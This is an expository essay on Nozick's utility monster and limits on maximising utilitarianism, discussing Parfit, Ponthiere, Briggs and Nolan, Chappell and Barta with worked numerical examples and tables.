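# Utility monsters and the limits of maximisation in ethics

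## Maximising the sum of wellbeing: the idea and its terms

Utilitarianism is a family of ethical theories on which people ought to bring about as much wellbeing as they can, giving everyone's wellbeing equal weight. Its classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who wrote in England in the late eighteenth and the nineteenth centuries. Much of the criticism since then has been that maximising total wellbeing seems, in extreme cases, to require things that almost nobody would accept. The best-known case is Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being that gains more from every resource than other people lose by giving it up. One natural response is to keep the concern for wellbeing but limit the maximising. However, a limit can apply to any of several parts of the theory, and one that helps with one problem may not help with another.

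### Outcomes, wellbeing and the sum

Utilitarianism is one kind of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends only on how good their outcomes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry splits the classical theory into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent, so a philosopher can drop one and keep the rest. Peter Vallentyne's *Consequentialism* (2006) separately states two claims that are enough to give the maximising rule. The first is that an act is permissible exactly when no alternative open to the agent has better consequences. The second is that one outcome is at least as good as another exactly when it contains at least as much total wellbeing. Together they make up maximising utilitarianism, which requires agents to choose the act that maximises the sum of individual wellbeing.

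Vallentyne illustrates the rule with three people and three possible acts. The first act gives Jane 40 units of wellbeing, Mary 30 and John 20; the second gives them 30, 20 and 40; the third gives them 0, 10 and 20. The totals are 90, 90 and 30, so the agent may do either of the first two acts, and the third is wrong.

Wellbeing here means how well a life goes for the one who lives it, and many writers call it "utility". Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. For Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, it was pleasure, and the greatest happiness was the largest surplus of pleasure over pain, with each quantity of pain cancelling an equal quantity of pleasure. Others hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's informed preferences are satisfied, or that some things, such as achievement or close relationships, are good for people whether or not they care about them. The maximising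 rule is compatible with any of these accounts, but it requires quantities, so that we can say, for example, that Jane gains 10 units if we choose one act over another while John loses 20. There is no sum to maximise without measurement this precise, and Vallentyne thinks it is unclear whether such measurement is possible even in principle.

Aggregation means combining the gains and losses of different individuals into one overall judgement, and utilitarians do it by adding. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes an implication that troubles many people, which is that preventing some number of mild headaches would be better than saving a person's life. The chapter replies that most people already accept such trades. Extremely low speed limits would save lives, but hardly anyone wants them because they would inconvenience so many drivers.

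### Dividing a cake

The economist Amartya Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, used the simplest setting for the rule, a cake of fixed size and a group of people who each get wellbeing only from their own share. The key quantity is marginal wellbeing, the extra wellbeing a person gets from one more unit of a resource. It normally falls as the person's share grows, since the fifth slice adds less wellbeing than the first.

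Suppose two people, Ada and Ben, share ten slices. In the first case, each gets wellbeing equal to the square root of the number of slices they receive, so one slice is worth 1, four are worth 2 and nine are worth 3. In the second case, Ben gets twice as much wellbeing as Ada from any given share.

| Ada's slices | Ben's slices | Total if the two are alike | Total if Ben gets twice as much from any share |
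|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 6.71 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 | 7.07 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 6.32 |

When the two people are alike, equal shares give the greatest total. Moving a sliver of cake from one to the other raises the sum as long as the recipient gains more than the giver loses. No such move remains once marginal wellbeing is the same for both, and for two people with the same curve that happens at equal shares. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity". The rule is to maximise the sum, and it produces equality only because the people happen to be alike.

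If Ben is twice as efficient as Ada, their marginal wellbeing is equal when he has eight slices and she has two. (A little more cake would then give either of them about 0.35 units per slice.) Equal shares would give Ben twice Ada's wellbeing, but the division that maximises the sum gives him four times hers. The effect grows quickly with efficiency, and on these square-root curves someone ten times as efficient as Ada gets a hundred times her share, which leaves her with about a tenth of a slice. The effect is weaker on a logarithmic curve, which flattens faster, and there someone twice as efficient gets only twice as much cake.

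Other curves also lead to harsher divisions. Suppose every slice is worth 1 to Ada and 2 to Ben, however many they already have. Their marginal wellbeing then never becomes equal, and the sum is greatest when Ben has the whole cake. Nozick's monster is a similarly extreme case. Sen gives a more general form of the rule in a footnote, which is to keep transferring until no further transfer would bring a gain larger than the loss.

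Sen's example pairs a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. The utilitarian division gives the wizard more income, so the disabled person has less money and also benefits less from each unit of it. The objection concerns people at a disadvantage in both total and marginal wellbeing. Someone who is badly off may well gain more than others from an extra unit of money, and then the same rule directs money to them. Anyone who gives the disadvantage some weight of its own departs from the utilitarian rule, which depends only on marginal utility, so Sen doesn't need the stronger premise that the worse off must always come first.

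Utilitarians often point out that a dollar adds far more to a penniless person's wellbeing than to a millionaire's, so their theory favours redistribution in practice. This holds when money affects people's wellbeing in roughly similar ways. But as Vallentyne observes, the tendency is towards equal resources, not equal wellbeing. Someone with severe depression may have as much money as a cheerful neighbour but a much worse life.

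### Why maximising appeals

Despite results like these, maximising the sum is attractive partly because it is impartial. Everyone's wellbeing counts, and no one's counts for more because of who they are. But impartiality alone isn't a reason to choose the sum over every other rule, because ranking outcomes only by the wellbeing of the worst-off person would be just as impartial about who people are.

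Maximising also appeals to people because it seems odd to prefer less good to more. Philippa Foot, a critic of utilitarianism, traced its hold on people to the "rather simple thought" that it can't be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, explains the force of this thought by a conception of rationality that people use everywhere, which holds that if a goal is desirable and one option is certain to achieve it better than another, it is rational, other things being equal, to take that option. Foot answered the simple thought by arguing that talk of better and worse states of affairs belongs to benevolence, which operates only within the limits set by justice, so the comparison has no clear sense where justice forbids an act. Scheffler replies that even people who are not consequentialists quite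 naturally describe a dilemma as one in which violating somebody's rights would produce better results on the whole. Scheffler's position seems stronger, because a defender of limits has to explain why one should sometimes decline the better outcome, and it usually isn't enough to deny that it is better. Still, the simple thought doesn't specify how to measure "better", and it gives no particular support to adding up wellbeing.

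For that one has to go to the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 offered an argument for the adding itself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an accessible version of it, and its central step fits into a pair of coin tosses. In one toss, heads gives both Ada and Ben something good and tails gives both something bad. In the other, heads gives Ada the good thing and Ben the bad one, and tails does the reverse. Each of them faces an even chance either way. So if the moral value of a gamble depends only on how good it is for each individual, the two tosses are equally good. Now assign values to outcomes so that a gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of what it may lead to (this is what expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, allows), and give the outcome that is bad for both the value zero. It follows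 that

½ × value(good for both) = ½ × value(good for Ada only) + ½ × value(good for Ben only),

and doubling each side shows that the value of benefiting both is the sum of the values of benefiting each alone.

An egalitarian will object at the first step, since one toss guarantees that Ada and Ben end up level and the other guarantees that they don't. Some philosophers accept the premise about individuals when outcomes are certain but reject it for gambles. Sen pointed out a gap at the end of the argument, where the numbers in the sum are "utilities" in the technical sense and need not rise in a straight line with wellbeing. The result is utilitarianism if they do, but if they rise along a curve that flattens, it is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. With a square-root curve, two people at five units each score a total of 4.47, while one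 at ten and one at zero score only 3.16. A utilitarian has to reject this curve because it runs from wellbeing to moral value. The curve in the cake example ran from slices to wellbeing, and every utilitarian accepts curves like that.

### Where a limit can go

*The Ambitions of Consequentialism* (McElwee, 2020) lists questions that the bare idea of consequentialism leaves open: which things to evaluate, what makes an outcome good, how its distribution matters, and how to judge acts or rules by the goodness of outcomes. It helps to divide limits on maximising in a similar way, according to which of five places they are put.

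There might be a limit to how much wellbeing a single life can hold. Such a limit would change how much wellbeing people can get, but not the instruction to maximise the sum. If Ben gets 2 units from each of his first six slices and nothing from any after that, the sum is greatest when he gets six slices and Ada gets four. Whether lives have such a limit depends on what minds are like and what wellbeing is.

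The limit might instead lie in how wellbeing is combined across lives. Vallentyne compares an outcome in which two people have a wellbeing of 0 and a third has 99 with one in which all three have 33. The totals are equal, but most people think the second outcome is better. Prioritarians and egalitarians build that judgement into their ranking of outcomes. Others deny that trivial benefits, such as relief from headaches, can ever add up to outweigh a life. Another view is that each increase in wellbeing adds less to the value of the world than the last, and that no amount can raise that value above a certain level.

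The usual rule for handling risk is to maximise expected wellbeing, weighting each possible result by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people (an expected 100) then beats an even chance of saving 150 (an expected 75). Few would dispute this, but the same rule also lets a tiny chance of an enormous benefit beat a certain modest one, and a limit could prevent that. Anyone who accepts the premises of Harsanyi's theorem cannot decide how to treat risk separately from how to combine different people's wellbeing. If they count each further gain in a person's wellbeing for less than the last, so as to protect the badly off, they must also think it better for one person to keep a moderate amount of wellbeing than to gamble it on an even chance of double or nothing. Most people would refuse that bet, so this implication is not a serious problem for the view.

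Portmore's *Consequentialism* describes every consequentialist theory as first ranking outcomes and then making the moral status of acts depend on that ranking. A maximising theory permits only acts with the best outcome. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the case of Sophie, who can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at a still greater one. On the maximising rule, saving nobody and saving 999 are both wrong. McElwee suggests that some of the trouble with this verdict comes from mistaking the claim that Sophie has most reason to save 1,000 for the claim that she deserves blame for saving 999. Other views don't always require the best outcome. Satisficing views require only an outcome that is good enough, and scalar views grade acts as better or worse without dividing them into right and wrong. Prerogatives let agents give their own interests extra weight,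 while side constraints forbid certain ways of treating people even when the results would be better.

Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method an agent should use to choose. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that people should calculate total happiness before every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the principle of utility to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers don't work through the equations before a shot. Someone who accepts the maximising criterion may therefore do more good by routinely keeping promises and telling the truth than by calculating.

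This answers the complaint that nobody could calculate all the consequences of an act, but it doesn't resolve the cake example. If giving Ben eight slices really produces the most wellbeing, then it is right by the maximising criterion. A cautious decision procedure can only give reasons to doubt that anyone has measured the wellbeing correctly.

"Bounded consequentialism" here means any view that keeps outcomes central but limits the instruction to maximise them, at any of these places. It is not the established name of a theory, and it covers some views, such as those with side constraints, that a strict definition of consequentialism would exclude. Some writers use the phrase, or the word "bounded", for limits on the reasoner, such as limited foresight. A 2022 essay, *Deontology and virtue ethics as “effective theories” of consequentialist ethics*, applies it to the mistakes people make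 when they compare a few options, look a short way ahead and trust the result. *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* proposes overridable maxims as an approximation to an act-consequentialist criterion, and *Bounded Morality* (2026) models whole ethical theories as strategies for moral reasoning with a fixed amount of computation. The wider sense used here also includes limits that would apply to a reasoner who could foresee everything.

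## Nozick's utility monster and the conditions for being one

The utility monster takes up only two sentences of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. They appear in a chapter on moral constraints, where Nozick argues that nobody may do certain things to a person even if the results would be better. He then asks whether such constraints also protect animals, in a passage that also circulates separately as *Constraints and Animals*.

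One position he considers there is "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which forbids sacrificing a human being for the benefit of others but allows sacrificing an animal whenever others gain more than it loses. A thoroughgoing utilitarian would also let us make a person suffer to spare an animal slightly greater suffering. Nozick thinks this permits too much even when the one we spare is another person. He then imagines utility monsters. Whatever other people give up for these beings, the monsters make "enormously greater gains" in utility than the people lose. If such monsters existed, he objects, utilitarianism would seem to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Likewise, if people are "utility devourers" who always gain more from an animal's sacrifice than the animal loses, the mixed position lets them sacrifice animals almost every time, and Nozick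 thinks this makes animals too subordinate to people.

### The argument and where people resist it

Nozick doesn't set the argument out in steps. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Maximising utilitarianism requires whichever act yields the greatest total wellbeing.
2. A single scale can measure both the monster's gains and everyone else's losses.
3. There could be a being that gains more from each sacrifice than others lose by it, however much it has already received.
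4. If there were such a being, the total would be greatest when everyone else had been sacrificed to it.
5. Morality would not require that sacrifice.

It follows that maximising utilitarianism is false.

Premise 1 only defines the theory, so a consequentialist who rejects it has to give up maximising. Nozick would do so by adding side constraints. Barta (2024), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, objects that refusing to require sacrifice would also excuse someone who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid getting wet. The objection seems unfair to Nozick, because a constraint on what we may do to other people doesn't settle how much we should give up to help them.

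The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Barta quotes, rejected premise 2 in 1995. If a person's utilities record only the order in which they rank their options, the size of the gap between two utilities means nothing, so it makes no sense to say that the monster gains more than others lose. Barta replies that practical decisions force us to make such comparisons anyway. A utilitarian can hardly use this objection, because it would also make total utility meaningless.

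Crooked Timber's *Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023) challenges premise 3 by pointing out that small improvements for a hundred people outweigh a trillionaire's loss. That is true because a trillionaire's marginal wellbeing is very low, but the monster's stays high by definition, so facts about rich humans can't rule it out. The post also treats utility as a way of comparing allocations rather than as a real thing. Anyone who takes that view can decline to give the monster a special scale, but they are then no longer adding up how well lives actually go.

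Whether premise 4 is true depends on how quickly the monster's marginal wellbeing falls as it consumes more, and on where the resources come from. If people grow the monster's food, total wellbeing may well be greater when they stay alive and fit to work.

That leaves premise 5. Some utilitarians accept that we would have to feed the monster, although Barta treats this as a last resort. Others doubt the intuition. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021) suggests that it may reverse if the monster starts out suffering massively.

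### Parfit's reply: a life nobody can imagine

The best-known reply, from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, mainly concerns whether such a being could exist. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls an imagined case deeply impossible if it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human nature. Other cases that we can't bring about are only technically impossible. He thinks Nozick's monster is deeply impossible.

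Parfit's argument starts from the size of the world's population, which was already several billion. He supposes that all these people get starvation rations and the monster gets everything else. A small fraction of the monster's resources would relieve an enormous amount of misery, so for this distribution to produce a greater total, the monster would need a life millions of times better than the best human lives. Parfit asks readers to think of the luckiest person they know, and then of a life a million times more worth living. The gap would be like the one between a human life at its best and the life of an oyster, if oysters are conscious at all. He argues that we cannot imagine the monster's life even dimly. If we could, we might not find Nozick's objection persuasive, because the monster would be a "god-like being" and we might begin to doubt our right to equality with it.

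Parfit grants that even a deeply impossible case can partly test a moral principle. Elsewhere in the book he mentions Einstein's question about what he would see if he could travel beside a beam of light, which is useful even though the case is deeply impossible. But two years later, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) denied that we can test a principle on a case we cannot even imagine.

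The earlier version is easier to defend. To apply utilitarianism to the monster, we only have to know that its gains are larger than our losses, which we can know without any idea of what its life is like. The difficulty of imagining the monster is a bigger problem for the intuition in premise 5, because someone who hears the word "monster" may well picture a very greedy human, and giving everything to a greedy human would be wrong by utilitarian standards too.

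It also matters whether the impossibility is deep. In the 1986 essay, Parfit considers a view on which the best outcome would be the painless destruction of all life on Earth, and he says that our inability to bring this about is no defence of the view. A utilitarian therefore can't dismiss the monster just because nobody knows how to make one. The laws of human nature may rule out a human monster, but they don't obviously rule out other kinds of being, and Barta thinks people may one day be able to build an artificial one. Parfit went on to describe a different "utility monster", an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. He thought we can imagine this one perfectly well, and it leads to his Repugnant Conclusion.

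### High marginal wellbeing without a high level

Parfit assumes that a monster must be extraordinarily well off. The economist Gregory Ponthiere denies this in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?* (2025), arguing that all that matters is how much the monster's wellbeing rises when it gets a little more.

The example of Ada and Ben sharing ten slices of cake shows why. Ben gets twice as much wellbeing as Ada from any given share, and the total is greatest when he has eight slices. If his wellbeing were 1,000 units lower at every possible share, perhaps because of a terrible illness that cake does nothing to cure, each slice would still add exactly as much as before. The total would therefore still be greatest when he has eight, so he would get most of the cake despite being far worse off than Ada. Nozick's wording supports this reading, since he wrote of greater "gains" in utility.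 Ponthiere misquotes the word as "sums", which would suit Parfit better.

A version of Parfit's point still holds. Suppose there are eight billion people, one loaf a day is enough to keep a person from starving, and the monster receives nearly all of the day's eight billion loaves. This division can only be best if the monster gains at least as much from its last loaf as a starving person would from a first one. No loaf adds more to the monster's wellbeing than the one before, so it gained at least that much from every earlier loaf. Together, the loaves must therefore make at least as much difference to the monster as saving nearly eight billion people from starvation would make to them. Ponthiere is right that the monster need not end up happy, since it might go from unimaginable agony to mild discomfort. But its wellbeing must still vary over a range billions of times larger than anything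 we know, which is no easier to imagine than a very high level of wellbeing. In a footnote, Ponthiere agrees with Parfit that a single monster cannot exist and rejects only Parfit's reason for thinking so.

### How little the others must be left with

Ponthiere then makes the definition exact. Divide an amount X of some resource between one individual M and N ordinary people, so that an equal share would be X/(1+N). M is an *S-utility monster* if and only if, for every ordinary person j,

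U_M′(X − NSX/(1+N)) ≥ U_j′(SX/(1+N)).

Here U_M is the function that turns M's resources into wellbeing, and U_j does the same for person j. The prime stands for marginal wellbeing, the slope of the function at the amount in brackets. Ponthiere assumes that everyone's wellbeing rises with resources, but with diminishing returns. S is the fraction of an equal share that each ordinary person has left, and it ranges from 0 up to (but not including) 1. On the right-hand side, person j has only that fraction, while on the left, M has everything that remains after each of the N ordinary people has received it.

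The condition therefore requires that M, who has nearly everything, would still gain at least as much from a little more as an ordinary person with almost nothing. When it holds, the division with the greatest total wellbeing leaves each ordinary person with at most the fraction S of an equal share. Ponthiere also proves the converse. M's marginal wellbeing only has to match that of each ordinary person individually, however many there are, because each small amount can go to only one of them.

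How small S has to be before we call someone a monster is an ethical question. Ponthiere thinks that setting S to 0, which would leave the others with nothing, is too narrow, since Nozick's objection would have the same force if they kept a little.

Suppose each person's wellbeing is a·ln(x), where x is the amount they receive, ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how efficiently they turn resources into wellbeing. Marginal wellbeing is then a/x, and equalising it makes people's shares proportional to their a. Suppose also that a monster with a = 1,000 lives among nine people with a = 1. The values of a add up to 1,009, so the monster gets 1,000/1,009 of the resource, or about 99 per cent. Each of the others gets about 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent under an equal split. The monster satisfies Ponthiere's condition for any S above roughly 0.01.

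Among a million such people, the same monster still gets a thousand times as much as anyone else, but that is only about 0.1 per cent of the total, and each of the others keeps 99.9 per cent of an equal share. To take 99 per cent of the total, it would need an a of 99 million among a million people, and nearly 800 billion among eight billion.

These results are specific to the logarithmic curve. In the table, the monster stays a thousand times as efficient as everyone else, and only the rate of diminishing returns changes.

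| Wellbeing from x units | Monster's share, as a multiple of another person's | Monster's part of the total among nine others | Monster's part of the total among a million others |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·x (returns don't diminish) | the others get nothing | 100% | 100% |
| a·√x | 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 50% |
| a·ln(x) | 1,000 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| a·(1 − 1/x) | about 32 | 78% | 0.003% |

Chappell describes the monster as a being that is more efficient than ordinary people at converting resources into wellbeing, "with no upper limit". The table suggests that the upper limit matters less than how steep the monster's curve still is when it already has most of the resource. Wellbeing on the logarithmic curve has no ceiling, yet the monster among a million people is almost harmless. On the curve in the last row, wellbeing can never exceed a, but the monster still takes more than three quarters of the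 resource from nine people.

The amount there is to divide can matter too, so the same being can be a monster in a rich society but not in a poor one. Barta distinguishes a "universal" monster, which has the highest marginal wellbeing in every situation, from partial monsters, which take over only in some situations. Suppose that nine ordinary people each get ln(x) wellbeing from x units, while a tenth being gets 0.1 from each unit, however many it has. An ordinary person's marginal wellbeing is 1/x, which falls to 0.1 once they have ten units. If there are only 50 units, total wellbeing is greatest when the nine people have all of them. If there are 1,000, it is greatest when the nine keep 90 and the tenth being gets the other 910, along with every unit produced after that.

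### Monsters in groups, and people who live longer

Suppose a second being exactly like M arrives. M no longer has higher marginal wellbeing than everyone else, so by Ponthiere's definition it stops being a monster, and its twin isn't one either. Yet between them they would still take nearly everything. Ponthiere therefore also defines an *S-collective utility monster*. This is a group of O people with the same curve who satisfy

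U_m′([X − NSX/(O+N)]/O) ≥ U_j′(SX/(O+N))

for every member m and every ordinary person j. An equal share is now X/(O+N), and the members divide among themselves whatever the ordinary people don't get. Each member needs to keep a high marginal wellbeing only over their own part of the spoils, which is a much weaker demand than the one on a single monster. In the logarithmic example, one being with a = 1,000 took 0.1 per cent from a million people. A thousand such beings would take half, and 99,000 of them would take 99 per cent. Ponthiere sets no limit on the size of the group, because Nozick objected to sacrificing some people for others whether the beneficiaries are few or many.

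The case that interests Ponthiere most is a group whose members simply live longer. Suppose that everyone has the same wellbeing curve U in each period of life, but N people live for one period and O people live for K periods. Someone who spreads x units evenly over K periods has a lifetime wellbeing of K·U(x/K), and their marginal wellbeing is U′(x/K). This is higher than the short-lived person's U′(x), because the same amount is spread more thinly and each period's share is still on the steep part of the curve. The greatest total gives each long-lived person K times as much as each short-lived person, which leaves the short-lived with X/(N+OK) each. That is less than the fraction S of an equal share exactly when

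K > 1/S + (1/S − 1)N/O.

This condition doesn't depend on the shape of U, so it applies to any curve with diminishing returns. It is easier to satisfy when the long-lived group is larger.

Ponthiere applies the condition to Australia, where the median age at death is 84 for women and 78 for men. He divides the population into a shorter-lived and a longer-lived half. The longer-lived die 25 to 30 years later on average, so their lives are about 40 per cent longer and K is 1.4. Since the groups are equal in size, N/O is 1 and the condition becomes K > 2/S − 1, which holds for every S above about 0.83. A utilitarian division would therefore leave each member of the shorter-lived half with about 83 per cent of an equal share. Ponthiere doubts that this treatment is unacceptable. If we call the longer-lived monsters only when the others keep less than a tenth of an equal share, then S is 0.1 and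 K has to exceed 19. With the shorter-lived dying at about 65, the longer-lived would have to live for more than 1,200 years. By this standard, the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years, would not be a monster relative to a single companion who lived for 80.

GLO's *Are Long-Lived Persons Utility Monsters?* (2022), which announced the working-paper version, claimed that Nozick's objection is most relevant for real ageing societies. The published article doesn't go that far, which seems right. In this model everybody consumes the same amount in each year of life, and the long-lived receive more only because they live more years. Even if they lived 19 times as long, few people would say they were preying on others by consuming the same amount each year, so a low S may not be enough by itself to make a division monstrous.

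A separate complaint about the same transfers is that people who die young have already missed out. To remedy this, Ponthiere and Leroux propose in *Utilitarianism and unequal longevities* that the planner work out how much consumption a longer life is worth and count it as consumption the long-lived have already had. Unlike the monster objection, this complaint depends on who is worse off.

Ponthiere also distinguishes his version of the objection from Nozick's. On Ponthiere's version, utilitarians go wrong if they leave ordinary people with too little, so it matters how small S is. Nozick thinks it is wrong to sacrifice one person's interests merely because someone else's wellbeing is more sensitive to resources, so he would object to taking even a small amount from the short-lived for that reason.

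### A hundred people at one table

*Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (Briggs and Nolan, 2015) describes a utility monster made up of people with ordinary utility curves. Six people are sharing a pie. The first sixth of the pie gives a person 32 units of wellbeing, and each further sixth gives half as much as the one before (16, 8, 4, 2 and 1), so a whole pie is worth 63. If the six are all alike, equal slices produce the greatest total. But next week doctors will divide one of them into a hundred people. She argues that a hundred people are already sitting in her chair, and that all of them will enjoy whatever she eats.

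If the other five give up their slices, they lose 5 × 32 = 160 units. The person with the appointment goes from one slice to the whole pie, a gain of 63 − 32 = 31 units. This is far too small to justify the transfer if it counts as one person's gain, but counted a hundred times it comes to 3,100 units, so the maximising rule gives her the whole pie. The result doesn't depend on the later lives of the hundred people, and would be the same if they had all forgotten the pie by the time of the operation. The case also doesn't require a life millions of times better than ours, so Parfit's reply doesn't apply to it.

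It does require two further assumptions. Briggs and Nolan call one of them *Multiple Occupancy*: two or more distinct people can completely overlap for a stretch of time. David Lewis and several other philosophers have defended this idea as an answer to a puzzle about identity. If one person splits into two, the two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, because they aren't identical to each other. Lewis's solution is that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the split. The other assumption, *Count the Happy People*, is that we find total wellbeing by adding up each person's wellbeing, counting people who currently share a body separately.

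The assumptions create a worse problem if someone lives long enough. Lewis imagined a Methuselah whose memories and character change completely every 137 years, so that any 137-year stretch of his life makes up a different person. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people are present at his 300th birthday. Their total wellbeing may already be infinite, in which case bringing him a cake would not increase it.

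A utilitarian could answer that Lewis himself counts people who share a body as one for as long as they share it. Briggs and Nolan reply that utilitarians want to make the world better over all of time, and a way of counting people at a single moment doesn't settle how to do that. They think it more promising to add up the wellbeing of "person-stages", the short periods that make up a person's life. The stage at the table then eats the pie once, and we count her enjoyment once. But many people think a life that begins badly and ends well is better than the same life in reverse, although both contain equally happy stages. Defenders of stages can deny that the first life is better, or say that how well a stage goes depends partly on what comes later. Utilitarians can also reject Multiple Occupancy, for example by holding that the original person ceases to exist at the operation and a hundred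 new people replace her.

Briggs and Nolan conclude that maximisers should either revise their view of what they are maximising or accept the verdict about the pie. Revising their view seems better, since only one body is eating the pie and it is hard to see how next week's operation could turn one enjoyable experience into a hundred.

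## Why the monster seems wrong, and whether other theories avoid it

Nozick's argument depends on the premise that morality would not require people to sacrifice themselves to the monster. Most people agree at once, but several features of the case could explain why. The monster takes things that belong to others, and feeding it demands enormous sacrifices from them. It is also a single individual set against everyone else, and most readers picture it as very well off already. Readers who can't imagine wellbeing on that scale may instead be reacting to a being that wouldn't gain more than the others lose.

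Chappell sets aside the worries about rights and about demanding too much, because many other cases raise them. He thinks the monster adds a different problem, which is that it seems absurd to let one individual's interests outweigh everyone else's combined. But that isn't always absurd. Anyone who would save a life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches already lets one person's interests outweigh those of a great many. Chappell makes the point with a second monster, for which the utilitarian verdict seems right.

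### A monster that starts in agony

He builds it in three steps, starting from the complaint, which he shares with Parfit, that nobody can imagine a life good enough to outweigh the rest of humanity. First, he spreads the benefits over time, so each sacrifice gives the monster another century of very good life. Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, calls a being like this a "Duration Utility Monster". We then have to imagine only a very long run of ordinary pleasures rather than a superhuman one.

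Chappell doubts that this is enough. Suppose someone can have fifty more good years for certain, or a coin toss between a hundred more and instant death. Taking the coin toss seems irrational, which suggests that a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty. He suggests that much of a life's value comes from completing certain central projects, and that an ordinary lifespan is long enough for those, so further years add little. However, the example only shows that extra years add less and less, not that their total value has a ceiling. If wellbeing grew with the logarithm of the years lived, the coin toss would still be a bad bet, but wellbeing could grow without limit.

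The second step is to lower the monster's starting point. Following Parfit, Chappell holds that there is no plausible cap on how bad suffering can be, so he imagines a being that suffers immensely at every moment and lives long enough for its wellbeing to be as far below zero as we like. When he first published the idea on his blog in 2018, a reader objected that killing the monster would do more good than feeding it, and Chappell agreed that it has to be unkillable.

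In the third step, the resources are a large pile that nobody owns yet. Anything that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. Maximising total wellbeing therefore gives the monster the whole pile. One individual still outweighs everyone else, but nobody has to give up anything they had. Chappell finds this allocation "very plausibly correct". That is his own judgement, not a survey result, but it is hard to see why a week of mild suffering should come first.

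He then considers a case in which people already hold the resources. Humanity has only a few years left, with no future generations to come, and people could end their lives early to relieve the monster's remaining suffering. Chappell grants that this obligation is much less obvious, but he defends it by asking why the monster should suffer just because the resources started out in human hands. His drop in confidence suggests that part of the reaction to Nozick's monster is about taking things from people, which was the subject Nozick was discussing when he introduced it.

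### Two explanations of the reversal

Chappell's first explanation for the different reactions to the two monsters is that people imagine the wrong being, one whose wellbeing has a modest upper limit. This works best if there is a limit to how good a life can be but none to how bad it can be. Pummer isn't sure that goodness and badness must either both have limits or both lack them. If they must, he would conclude that there is also no limit to how good a life can be, because it is so hard to deny that another day in hell makes a life worse.

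The second explanation is for readers who insist they can imagine Nozick's monster. Feeding it makes a happy being happier, while feeding the suffering monster helps the worst-off being there is. The prioritarian intuition, that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, would explain why people react differently to the two monsters. Chappell thinks this should comfort utilitarians, who can treat the intuition as a rule of thumb learned from cases where the same resources help the badly off more.

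That reduces the monster to a more familiar disagreement, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks priority for the badly off matters in its own right. The two monsters also differ in that one gains pleasure and the other is relieved of pain. To separate the two factors, we could imagine a being whose agony nothing can relieve, but which gets intense pleasure from each resource. If we are less inclined to feed this being than Chappell's monster, some of our sympathy for Chappell's monster is about relieving its pain rather than about how badly off it is.

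### Ten units to share

A referee of Chappell's paper suggested a harder case. The monster is at −220 and nine other individuals are at −200. There are ten units of a resource, and each unit can relieve two points of suffering for the monster or one point for anyone else.

| Division | Monster | Each of the nine | Total relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | −218 | −199 | 11 |
| All ten to the monster | −200 | −200 | 20 |

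Giving everything to the monster produces more relief, helps the worst off and leaves everyone equal, so utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians should all favour it. Some people still prefer to give each one unit. Chappell asks how they could justify this, since treating people identically is fair when their interests are identical, and here the monster needs the help more and benefits more from it.

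A defender of broad sharing can answer that people should receive help in proportion to their claims. If claims depend on how far below zero someone is, the monster gets 220/2,020 of the ten units, or about 1.1. If they depend on how much a unit would help, it gets 2/11 of them, or about 1.8. Either way, the monster receives more than anyone else, but the nine others, who are suffering terribly, also get some help. Sharing provides eight or nine fewer points of relief than giving the monster everything, which is a real loss, but the preference for sharing doesn't seem confused.

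The case also helps Chappell by stopping at ten units. With a thousand, maximising the total would still give the monster every one, leaving it at +1,780 and the other nine at −200. This is Nozick's monster again. Someone might give it the first ten units because it is the worst off, but that reason doesn't apply to the other 990.

### Classifying monsters by what they leave

Barta looks instead at what happens to everyone else, and distinguishes five kinds of monster by how their wellbeing responds to resources.

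| Kind | The monster's wellbeing as it receives more | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Rises steeply at a constant rate | They get nothing |
| Sub-optimal | Rises slowly at a constant rate | They get something, but never enough to satisfy them |
| Para-optimal | Flattens towards a ceiling it never reaches | They come close to being satisfied |
| Optimal | Reaches a peak at a finite amount | They can all be satisfied if there is enough |
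| Supra-optimal | Rises faster and faster | Existing people are satisfied first, but newcomers get nothing |

Barta thinks much of this is acceptable. A tall person needs more food than a short one, and people often have to settle for less than they want so that others can eat. He objects to the endless demand for wellbeing, which he takes to imply a demand for infinite wellbeing. A finite mind can't have that, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. This leaves only the optimal kind and perhaps the para-optimal.

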